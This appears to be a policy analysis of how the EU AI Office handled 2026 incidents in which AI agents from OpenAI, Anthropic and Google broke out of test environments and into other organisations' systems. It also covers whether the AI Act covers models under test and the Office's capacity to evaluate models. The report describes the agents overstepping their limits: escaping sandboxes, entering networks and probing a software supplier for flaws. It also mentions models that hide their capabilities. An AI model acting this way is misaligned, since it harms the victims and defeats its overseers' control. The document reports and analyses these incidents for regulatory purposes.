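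Regnier also said that reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be "precise and accurate about the measures you are aiming to take". The Next Web took this as a sign that the Commission was reading the substance of the report. Regnier may also have been politely complaining that OpenAI's measures were too vague, but he did not criticise the company directly.

### RubyGems and the threat of a recall

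On Friday 11 September, researchers published their findings about RubyGems. The same day, a journalist asked Regnier at the Commission's daily briefing about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. He said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could evaluate models, demand that companies reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

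Cornelißen, who quotes the statement from AFP, considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. But Regnier described powers the Commission already had under Article 93, and he did not announce that it would use them. He also said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission declined to comment on which versions of their models were available in the EU.

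A recall would also have been an awkward remedy. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, so the Office could not have taken it off the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider threatened with a restriction could say it had fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He thought it more useful to ask how the Office could prevent the next incident. For example, it could check whether companies keep the promises they made in the code, or require them to limit a model's internet access until they have solved its safety problems.

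On 16 September, OpenAI published further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. On 18 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not sent a formal report about RubyGems. The Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. It was also talking to OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models.

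The spokesperson confirmed only that there was no formal report, although Euractiv wrote in its headline that OpenAI had failed to report the incident in accordance with EU rules. Whether OpenAI should have filed a report depends on what the agents did. If they only downloaded public information, OpenAI had little to report. If they tried to exploit a security flaw on a site that supplies software to many other companies, the case for a report is much stronger, even if the attempt failed. Euractiv inferred from the three cases that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

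The Commission saw no need for new laws. A spokesperson, asked about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier AI development, said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced she would bring the leading companies together to discuss the pace of development. Benifei agreed that the Office had the legal powers it needed, but told Soares that the Commission had to give it the political backing, resources and expertise to use them immediately.

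### Who told the Office, and when

| Incident | Who first publicly named the developer | What the Commission received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | Researchers, 11 September | No formal report by 18 September |
| DSEwiki (OpenAI) | Reuters, from researchers' findings, 4 September | A report by 7 September, according to Reuters and AFP; none, according to Euractiv |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | OpenAI, 21 July | Notice before the incident became public, and a report under the AI Act |
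| Three companies (Anthropic) | Anthropic, 30 July | Notice before the incident became public; no confirmation of a formal report |
| Three companies (Google) | Google, 18 September | No public confirmation of any notice or report |

The companies were most open about break-ins that were about to become public anyway or that they had decided to announce. Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed an attack by an unknown AI when OpenAI came forward. But OpenAI did not formally report the RubyGems incident even after researchers had exposed it, and the wiki incident had been out of public view for months.

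This pattern could have an innocent explanation. The Hugging Face breach was the most damaging of OpenAI's known incidents, so it was the most likely to become public and to meet the legal test. OpenAI may also have needed time to work out what thousands of agents had been doing in the spring. But according to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before 4 September. If so, at least part of the delay was deliberate.

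The AI Office is not known to have discovered any of these incidents or made them public. It could hardly have discovered them, because it has no continuous view of the companies' test environments. DIGITAL SME noted that almost everything known about the Hugging Face breach came from the company responsible for it. Outsiders had to find the traces of the spring incidents on public websites. An agent that enters a private network may leave no traces that researchers can see, and the Office then depends on the developer or the victim to report the breach.

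Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report. In the EU, the Act legally requires them to report serious incidents, but the claim is still largely true in practice because the company usually knows first and makes the initial judgement about whether an incident is serious. The Commission could reduce that discretion by publishing a clear threshold that also covers cases where an agent escapes but does no damage. It could also publish the date each report arrives, so that outsiders could at least tell whether it came before or after news coverage of the incident.

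### The October information requests

On 9 October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the Office's first information requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Five days later, at an AI summit in Dublin, she mentioned the requests again and said the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act (Euronews, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

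According to Constantin, Virkkunen named neither OpenAI nor Anthropic in her Dublin speech. Euronews reported the same day that the Office had sent requests to both companies, and the Commission's spokesperson confirmed this to Bloomberg in December. Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks incidents with AI agents, says instead that Virkkunen disclosed these requests in the speech.

Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office had judged the documents insufficient, according to Euronews. The formal requests allowed the Commission to fine either company for an incomplete answer.

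In its requests, the Office asked for more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU, according to unnamed people quoted by Bloomberg (summarised in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If they are right, the Office still lacked a satisfactory answer to a fairly basic question more than two months after the companies first briefed it. The answer could affect the case, because a systemic risk under the Act must have a significant effect on the EU market. The wiki in Graz was in the EU, but the press linked the requests to the Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins, not to the wiki.

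The Office sent its requests in October, though it could have sent them from 2 August. According to act legal, the Commission considers that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and easily lost or overwritten by the time a company notices what happened. This is a strong argument for demanding logs early. But the Office would have struggled to write precise questions in the first week of August, and the documents it received voluntarily presumably helped it see what was missing. A short formal request in August to preserve and supply the most important records, followed by detailed questions in October, might have combined the advantages of acting early and waiting.

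The Commission has not published a timeline, so it is also unclear exactly when the requests went out. The first press report appeared on 12 October, two days before the Euronews article. The further questions reported in November may have been a second round, sent after the Office had read the first answers.

By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic and was testing them, so the Office was not relying on the companies' answers alone. A later section describes this testing.

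### The cases in preparation

On Friday 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Its unnamed sources said the Commission could open them in December but might not decide until January. Stanciuc relayed the report two days later without mentioning Google, although Google's Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems. Bloomberg's sources may not have discussed Google, whose incident became public seven weeks after Anthropic's.

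The sources also said that, although the AI Act exempts research, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On this theory, the Commission would have to show that the company should have foreseen the danger and taken better precautions, such as checking that a test environment was really cut off from the internet. It would not have to show that the break-in itself was illegal under the Act.

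Timing is another difficulty, because OpenAI's known break-ins took place in the spring and in July, and Anthropic announced its own on 30 July, all before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case against failings that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment that a company was still using in September, or a report due in the spring that it had still not sent in the autumn. The RubyGems incident might therefore give the Commission a simpler case against OpenAI than the Hugging Face incident would, if the Commission could show that the RubyGems incident was serious enough to report. Nothing in Stanciuc's account indicates that the Commission plans to include RubyGems.

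Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law. A case could end with binding commitments, for instance on how a company isolates its tests, instead of a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic might prefer commitments to a long dispute about what happened in July, and the Commission would get safer tests without having to prove that the Act covers the tests.

Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment. The Commission's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was "currently assessing the replies" from both companies, but did not confirm that it was preparing proceedings.

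## Does the AI Act cover models that escape during testing?

The AI Act almost certainly applies when a model already on sale in the EU escapes during a test. It probably does not apply to a model that its developer has never offered or used there. The hardest question is whether it covers an unreleased version of a model on sale, because that depends on whether the two versions count as one model. The Commission says they do, but no court has ruled on this. The cases the Commission is reportedly preparing against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on the answer.

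### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act's scope "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" that takes place before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Under Recital 25, the same exclusion covers "product-oriented" research, but the company must comply once that research leads to a system that it places on the market or puts into service.

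The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A regulator could argue that a test that reached real servers took place in such conditions, but no developer intended its agent to break into another company's network.

A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models and systems that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reads it narrowly. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats research as scientific if it happens on a laboratory scale and under controlled conditions. A small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it would be an example.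 The comparison has limits because, as Pistillo concedes, some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider. Still, a cybersecurity test of a model that a company hopes to sell looks like product research, so the company would have to rely on Article 2(8).

The definition of a general-purpose model contains a third exclusion, for models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before their release. Under Recital 97, the exclusion applies only if research, development and prototyping are the model's *sole* purpose. If a company experiments with an unreleased model and also lets its engineers write everyday software with it, the definition might exclude the model, but the recital would not.

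### What counts as placing a model on the market

All of this depends on when a model reaches the market. The Act uses three linked terms:

| Term | Applies to | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making available on the market | Models and systems | Supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free |
| Placing on the market | Models and systems | Making it available on the EU market for the first time |
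| Putting into service | Systems only | Supplying it for first use to a deployer, or for the provider's own use in the EU, for its intended purpose |

Under Recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model also counts as placed on the market.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of placing a model on the market, such as offering it through an API or in a chatbot. Another example is using a model internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

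None of the examples involves an accident. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent which escapes during development has been put into service (quoted by Bot Mutiny). The wording supports him, because a company supplies a product deliberately and an agent that breaks out of a test is not serving its intended purpose. The Commission therefore has a better chance if it argues that the company already had duties before the escape, rather than treating the escape as a kind of release.

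### The argument for coverage

That argument runs in five steps:

1. Article 55 places duties on anyone who provides a model with systemic risk, as OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly do.
2. Those duties include assessing and mitigating risks that "may stem from the development" of such a model.
3. A model's life begins with its large pre-training run and includes all the provider's later work on it.
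4. Testing is part of that life, so the provider must consider beforehand whether the model could get out, and take precautions.
5. An escape is evidence that the provider did this badly.

The second step has the firmest legal basis, because it rests on an article of the Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A from before the duties began, acknowledges the testing exemption but notes that some duties "explicitly or implicitly pertain to the development phase" of models intended for the market. The clearest example is the duty to notify the Commission of a large model, which can fall due before training ends. The exemption therefore can't be as absolute as it looks. If it removed every duty before release, a company would have to send this notification under a law that did not yet apply to it.

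The third step comes from the guidelines, which treat further development as part of the same model's lifecycle "whether before or after the model has been placed on the market". The guidelines build on two recitals that call for risk management and cybersecurity over the entire lifecycle. Signatories to the code of practice also agree to manage risks during development, and to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, so they would find it awkward to argue that risk management starts at release. They could still say they volunteered to do more than the Act requires.

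The last step needs the most evidence, and the Commission's cases could reportedly rest on it. A company might have foreseen an escape and isolated its test properly, but the model still got out through a software flaw that nobody knew about. The company would have much more trouble defending a test environment that it had connected to the internet by mistake.

The Commission has explained its position in two ways that don't quite match. It told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On that view, a company that isolates a test poorly is in breach even if nothing escapes. An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official may have been describing which cases the Commission would pursue. As a statement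 of law, the official's account is harder to defend, because Article 2 does not make the Act's application depend on an escape.

### The argument against

Scannell told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and that lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping from tests. His second remark matters because these cases could end in fines. A court may interpret a safety law broadly to cover a new danger, but it will be more careful about punishing a company for something that lawmakers did not foresee and the text appears to exempt.

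Zhang Ying (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the Act's definitions in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out prototypes, a provider is someone who places a model on the market, and placing on the market means supplying the model in the EU for the first time. Together, these definitions make release a condition for all the duties of model providers, including cybersecurity and incident reporting. Zhang regards this as a structural gap in the Act, which lawmakers wrote with finished models in mind.

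Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less certain, telling Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He called the Act "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. Laws of this kind usually regulate what a manufacturer sells, while other laws cover dangers inside the factory.

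Opponents of coverage can also read the word "development" in Article 55 as describing where the provider of a released model must look for risks. For example, a model might have learned during training to hide what it can do, and the provider would have to consider this before customers used it. On this reading, Article 55 doesn't regulate training as it happens. The duty to notify is harder to reconcile with the opponents' position, because a company can't perform it retrospectively. Opponents could accept it as an exception and argue that it shows lawmakers knew how to write a duty that applies before release.

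Much of the language about a model's whole life comes from sources that cannot override Article 2. Pistillo cites Court of Justice rulings that a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot depart from it. The Commission's guidelines state that they do not bind providers and that only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Pistillo also mentions California's Senate Bill 53, which expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the "internal use" of their models. The EU Act has no comparable sentence, but this difference proves little because California passed its law a year later, when internal use was a more familiar concern.

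AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU can fall under the Act. Pistillo argues that if a strict reading excluded general-purpose models inside the company, the Act would cover weaker AI while exempting the most capable. That is a good reason to amend the Act, and perhaps to read an ambiguous provision broadly, but it doesn't justify reading in a provision the Act lacks.

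### A model already on sale in the EU

The exemption covers testing "prior to" placing a model on the market, which happens only once, when the company first makes the model available. Suppose a company launches a model in Europe in May 2026, and a copy escapes from a cybersecurity test in July. The test falls outside the exemption because the model was already on the market, so the company's duties apply in full.

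Euronews reported that lawyers doubted the Commission's power to act because the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market. That main objection doesn't apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, because it was already available in Europe.

A company might argue that the model it tested was not the one customers use, because it had switched off safeguards for the test. This argument is weak if the company only removed filters around the same trained network, since removing them gives it more reason to isolate the test.

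Harm to an EU organisation does not change whether the Act applies here. The provider must assess "possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks that never materialise. If the agent broke into only a Brazilian company, the Commission could still ask whether the developer had considered that the agent might reach a European hospital. Harm in the EU would make the danger easier to prove, might make the incident reportable and could justify a larger fine. It would not by itself prove a systemic risk, because the Act's definition covers only risks that can spread at scale.

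### An unreleased version of a model on sale

Now suppose the company trains the May model further, and the new version escapes in July, before its own launch. Under the guidelines, both versions count as the same model because they come from the same large pre-training run. The company placed that model on the market in May, so the exemption no longer applies to it.

The weak point in the Commission's position is that it treats outsiders differently from the original developer. A customer who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For example, if a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, further training with 1.2 × 10^25 would add 40%. The Commission would normally hold a customer who did this responsible for a modified model, but if the original developer did it, the Commission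 would consider it the same model as before.

The difference exists because the threshold for customers decides which of two companies is responsible, whereas the original developer is responsible for its own work in any case. But the guidelines also quote a general principle of EU product law that a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls". A developer could use this principle to argue that its much more capable version is a new model, still in testing and therefore exempt.

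The Commission's definition can also work against the Commission, because later versions of a model from before August 2025 share that model's extended deadline. The Act could then cover an escaped version even though its developer did not yet have to comply. But a company that has used this definition to postpone its duties would struggle to reject it when one of its unreleased versions escapes.

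If the new model comes from a separate pre-training run, it is a different model even in the Commission's view. If the company intends to sell it in Europe but has not yet done so, coverage depends entirely on whether "development" in Article 55 prevails over the testing exemption. The text is unclear, although the duty to notify gives the Commission some support. If the company later releases the model, it must take the escape into account when it assesses the model's risks. But if it abandons the launch, the Commission can rely only on the disputed duties from the development phase.

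Whether the AI Act's rules cover a model depends on whether the company has placed it on the market, and harm in the EU during a test does not meet that condition. The official who spoke to Euronews would instead treat harm in the EU as decisive for an unreleased model. The Act mentions effects on the EU market in its definition of systemic risk, where they help to show what kind of danger a model poses.

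### A model never offered in the EU

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was one that OpenAI used only internally. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) draws on this case to warn that companies "cannot assume that what stays in-house stays out of scope". If that model came from the same pre-training run as one on sale in Europe, the Commission could treat it as a version of the released model. It is less clear what happens if it came from a different run.

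If the company used the model only for experiments in California, the Act probably does not cover it. Article 2 requires a model to be placed on the EU market, and the company has not supplied this one in the EU. It would therefore owe no duties for the model and would not need the testing exemption. Recital 97 says that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". In its questions and answers, the Commission interprets this to mean that such models can't benefit from the exception for purely internal processes. But losing that exception would not bring this model under the Act, because it still would not have been placed on the EU market.

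Internal use can change the answer. If the company builds the model into a coding agent and gives it to its staff, including some in a European office, Pistillo argues that the company has put a system into service for its own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, the model inside the agent then counts as placed on the market, so any later tests take place after that placement. The Commission's example of essential internal processes might lead to the same result, for instance if the model screens messages from a chatbot's European users.

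This route is plausible, but it depends heavily on a recital, and Pistillo acknowledges that the meaning of "in the Union" is unclear. A developer could also avoid it by keeping its most dangerous model away from European staff and products, which would weaken the EU's claim to supervise that model.

Harm to an EU organisation is mainly a question of fairness here, because the victim had no dealings with the model. Euronews noted that the attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU, and reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The comparison explains why somebody should be responsible, but it does not show that the AI Act holds them responsible. A laboratory that released a virus would normally be held responsible under laboratory safety laws, and a law on selling vaccines might not apply to it.

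The Act applies to some foreign companies whose AI systems produce output that is "used in the Union". But that rule covers AI systems rather than models, and the victim of a break-in does not use the attacker's output in any ordinary sense.

Gori pointed to the EU's directive on product liability, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. For AI, he said, the question is whether a company need only say that it did not want the escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. The second test is more sensible. But the directive deals with compensation and does not give the AI Office power over a model that the AI Act does not cover.

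### What the Commission or a court would have to settle

The AI Act's text best supports a case based on a model already on sale. Even then, each model's role in the Hugging Face attack would be difficult to establish, because released and unreleased models took part together. The Commission would need detailed logs to show what each one did. OpenAI could argue that GPT-5.6 Sol played a minor role and that an exempt model caused most of the damage. The Commission could answer that OpenAI had to consider what its released model might do in that test, including with help from other models.

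For the other models, a decision would have to take a position on several points that the Act leaves open:

- whether "development" in Article 55 creates duties before release, or only identifies a source of risk in released models;
- whether two versions from one pre-training run are the same model for the purposes of the testing exemption;
- which internal uses place a model on the EU market, and whether the staff or computers involved must be in the EU;
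- whether damage in the EU can ever bring an unreleased model within the Act.

The Commission can answer these questions in a decision, but a company can challenge that decision in court. The judges would also have to consider whether the company could have known that its conduct was unlawful. The guidelines, though not binding, would help the Commission on this point. It published them in July 2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI and Anthropic had ample notice of how it understood a model's lifecycle.

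## Can the AI Office test frontier models itself?

The AI Office has the legal power to test frontier models, but the unit that would test them has only a few dozen people, so the Office has hired outside specialists to help. By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not announced a formal evaluation of any model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, but it got access by agreement with the companies, not through the AI Act.

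### Staff and budget

The 36 people Stan counted in July 2026 work in the unit that evaluates frontier models. The whole Office is about four times as large. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. In June, Virkkunen told him that the Office had more than 140 staff, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. She said the safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

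Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts combined staffing in the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance at 71. It also says the Commission had advertised new contract posts and expected about 40 to become available across both units during 2027.

| Who | Number | When | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole Office | More than 140 | June 2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
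| Safety unit | Over 40 | June 2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
| Safety unit | 36 | July 2026 | Stan |
| Safety and compliance units together | 71 | End of July 2026 | Politis |
| New posts in those two units | About 40 | During 2027 | Politis |

The two figures for the safety unit may differ because people left, or because one figure includes temporary staff. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to begin monitoring AI companies. If these are the posts that Politis describes, most of the new team had not yet arrived when enforcement began.

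Recruitment has been difficult for years. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found recent job postings offering salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at very low rates. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Commission staff must also be EU citizens, and hiring takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The Office did attract some well-regarded researchers, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute, but at least two of its staff left for the UK institute in 2025.

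Less is known about the Office's funding. Transformer cites a figure of €46.5 million from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, but does not specify how many years it covers or how much is for testing.

### Contracts for outside testing

The Office set aside €9,080,000 for technical help with AI safety, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. It divided the work into six contracts. Five each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. The sixth is for software and cloud infrastructure to test models that work as agents.

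For each risk, the contractors first hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and how much danger is too much. They then build tests to measure the risk. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, asks for new tests that are "private to the Commission" and for the use of public ones. The Office can also order more complex work, such as red-teaming (adversarial testing) or uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help.

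Private tests are worth paying for because a company can train its model on a public test. A model that has learned to refuse the exact questions in a well-known test of biological knowledge will look safe, even if it answers the same questions when they are reworded.

The non-profit FAR.AI leads the CBRN contract, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and three subcontractors, according to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI will also do red-teaming for the contract on manipulation. The consultancy Technopolis Group, which had helped the Office prepare the code of practice, won the work on sociotechnical risks.

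FAR.AI's contract lasts three years. If the others do too, the Office is spending about €3 million a year on all six contracts, or roughly €500,000 on each. That probably pays for a handful of specialists per risk. The contracts give the Office expertise it could not have recruited quickly, but they would not pay for thorough tests of every new frontier model.

### The lead scientific adviser and the Scientific Panel

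The Office was slow to fill its top scientific post, lead scientific adviser. Applications closed in December 2024, and the European Commission announced Alessandro Abate's appointment about nineteen months later, at the end of July 2026. His work on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems suits the job well. He advises on model testing and evaluation, but also on innovation and adoption.

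The Scientific Panel arrived late too. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before it could enforce the rules. But according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the Commission didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, ten months into that year.

The 60 members serve renewable two-year terms. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, and the members include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Abate was still on the list in November, which is a little awkward because members are supposed to give the Office independent advice and he also works for it.

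The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the Office. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses "a concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. An alert has to identify the provider's point of contact and give the facts and reasons behind it. Under the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a majority of the members must approve it, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled.

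The panel needs the support of only a third of its members (20 of 60) to ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. The Office can refuse, and it doesn't have to act on an alert either. Under Article 90, as published on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "may exercise" its powers after an alert, once it has informed the AI Board.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on models escaping control, how well people can monitor what models do, and AI that improves itself. The Commission has not announced any qualified alerts. An alert about the summer's break-ins would have added little, because the Commission already knew about them. The power to issue alerts is more likely to be useful when a panel member's own research reveals a danger that neither the Office nor the developer has noticed.

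### How a formal evaluation works

Suppose the Office wants to know whether a model with systemic risk can break out of a test environment. Under Article 92 and the Commission's rules of procedure, it would go through these steps:

1. The Office consults the AI Board. It does not need the Board's approval.
2. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about the provider's own tests and safeguards, but it can skip this step.
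3. The Commission adopts a decision that requests access to the model. The decision must give the legal basis, reasons and deadline, mention the fines for refusing, and specify the technical means of access.
4. The Commission's staff or independent experts test the model.
5. The Commission decides whether the results call for further action.

The rules allow several kinds of access, and the European Commission must choose what is appropriate for the purpose of the evaluation. For a test of whether a model can escape, each would allow something different:

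| Access | What testers could do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Programming interface (API) | Give the model tasks and watch what it does |
| Source code | Check the software that is supposed to contain the model |
| Model weights | Run or alter the model themselves, for instance to remove its habit of refusing |
| Hosting infrastructure | Look for routes from the provider's servers to the internet |
| System state during use | Change an agent's situation halfway through a task and see how it reacts |

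The Commission can also set minimum technical requirements, including how fast the model must respond and how much work it must handle. These requirements can determine whether a test is practical. An evaluation that needs 500,000 queries would take about 35 days at 10 queries a minute, but a little over eight hours at 1,000 a minute. The provider must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation.

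Access to weights is the most revealing kind of access and also the most dangerous. If the Office kept a copy of a frontier model's weights on its own computers, it would have to protect them from the same potential thieves it has asked the companies about. It could avoid this by testing the model on the provider's servers with logging switched off, but it would have to trust that the provider had switched it off.

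The Commission can find outside testers through an open call or ordinary procurement, or it can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. A provider can object to an expert in writing. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, such as independence from AI companies.

Christoph points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. People usually learn to test these models by working with the companies that build them. The Commission must take recent contracts with those companies into account, but the rules don't automatically exclude someone who has one. A strict approach would protect the tests from bias but might leave too few qualified evaluators.

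Article 92 sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation and does not require the Commission to publish the results. Bad results could lead to a fine, binding commitments or a request for measures.

### No announced evaluation by December 2026

In his September warning to the companies, which Cornelißen quotes, Regnier mentioned evaluations only as a possibility. In December the Commission said it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only information requests, which implies that it had not demanded access to either company's models under Article 92.

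The only evidence that the Commission has not evaluated other providers' models is that it has announced no such evaluations. It could evaluate a model without telling the public, although the governments represented on the AI Board would know because the Office has to consult them first.

The Office may not have reached that stage, because it was still reading the companies' answers. But it could have investigated systemic risks without waiting for them, and it had an obvious reason to after agents escaped over the summer. The European Commission said the Office had already established "the structures and competencies needed" to use its powers. No public test has yet shown whether it can carry out an evaluation.

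### How ENISA got access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic unveiled the first version of Mythos in April 2026 and described it as better than most people at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. European institutions were not among them at first, and thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen in May to request access for ENISA.

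According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because of the short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. Regnier said that once the Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed".

Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and invited it to arrange access for ENISA. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. But the two sides still had to agree on terms. According to a source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, the EU had to set up a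 framework for "secure access" on its own side, so Anthropic was not responsible for all of the delay.

The US government caused some of the delay. A directive barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, the newer version, and Anthropic had to switch the model off worldwide, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, but for a time only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.

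On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the Commission also confirmed access to GPT-6 Astra, and that ENISA had previously received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber.

How long the EU waited for access to Mythos 5 depends on the starting point. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* counts five months from Anthropic's announcement in April. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts three months from the model's release to selected partners. The Commission confirmed access 104 days after the meeting in San Francisco. ENISA got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, but comparing the two waits is unfair because OpenAI had released Astra, while Anthropic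 was still restricting Mythos.

The Commission's new powers may have helped ENISA get access. It got access less than six weeks after the powers took effect, and Anthropic knew that refusing could lead to a formal demand. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers took effect, and the Commission has not said whether they made a difference.

The power to test models is in Article 92 of the AI Act, and the Commission did not need that power to reach an agreement. The Next Web instead cited Article 55 as the basis for ENISA's tests and presented them as an early example of the Act being applied.

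Techzine reported that ENISA may use Mythos only for defence, which would normally mean finding flaws in European systems so that their owners can fix them, not checking whether Anthropic complies with the Act. If ENISA found that the model was dangerously hard to contain, the Office could open its own evaluation based on that finding. It could not request measures against a systemic risk based on ENISA's tests alone, because Article 93 requires an evaluation under Article 92 first.

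Under a voluntary arrangement, the company can also limit what it provides. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, the latest version at the time, and neither Anthropic nor the Commission disclosed which safeguards were active in the version it received. The Commission and ENISA are working on a standard approach for future models. It includes a secure testing platform, which they plan to finish by the end of 2026 with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

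### Is the Office large enough?

Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the open letter on enforcement, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph, who reports the recommendation, does not explain how Pour Demain arrived at that number, so it is better treated as an informed opinion. The Commission does not appear to have responded publicly to the recommendation. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people between them.

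With the posts planned for 2027, the two units would have about 111 people. To reach 160 by 2030, they would then need to add about 16 a year, which looks achievable if the Office can solve its hiring problems. But not all of these people would supervise models, since the Office is now also responsible for some AI systems.

If ten companies have models with systemic risk, testing each company's models for the five types of risk in the Office's contracts would mean covering 50 combinations of company and risk. With 36 people, that is fewer than one person for each. The same people also have to read safety frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports.

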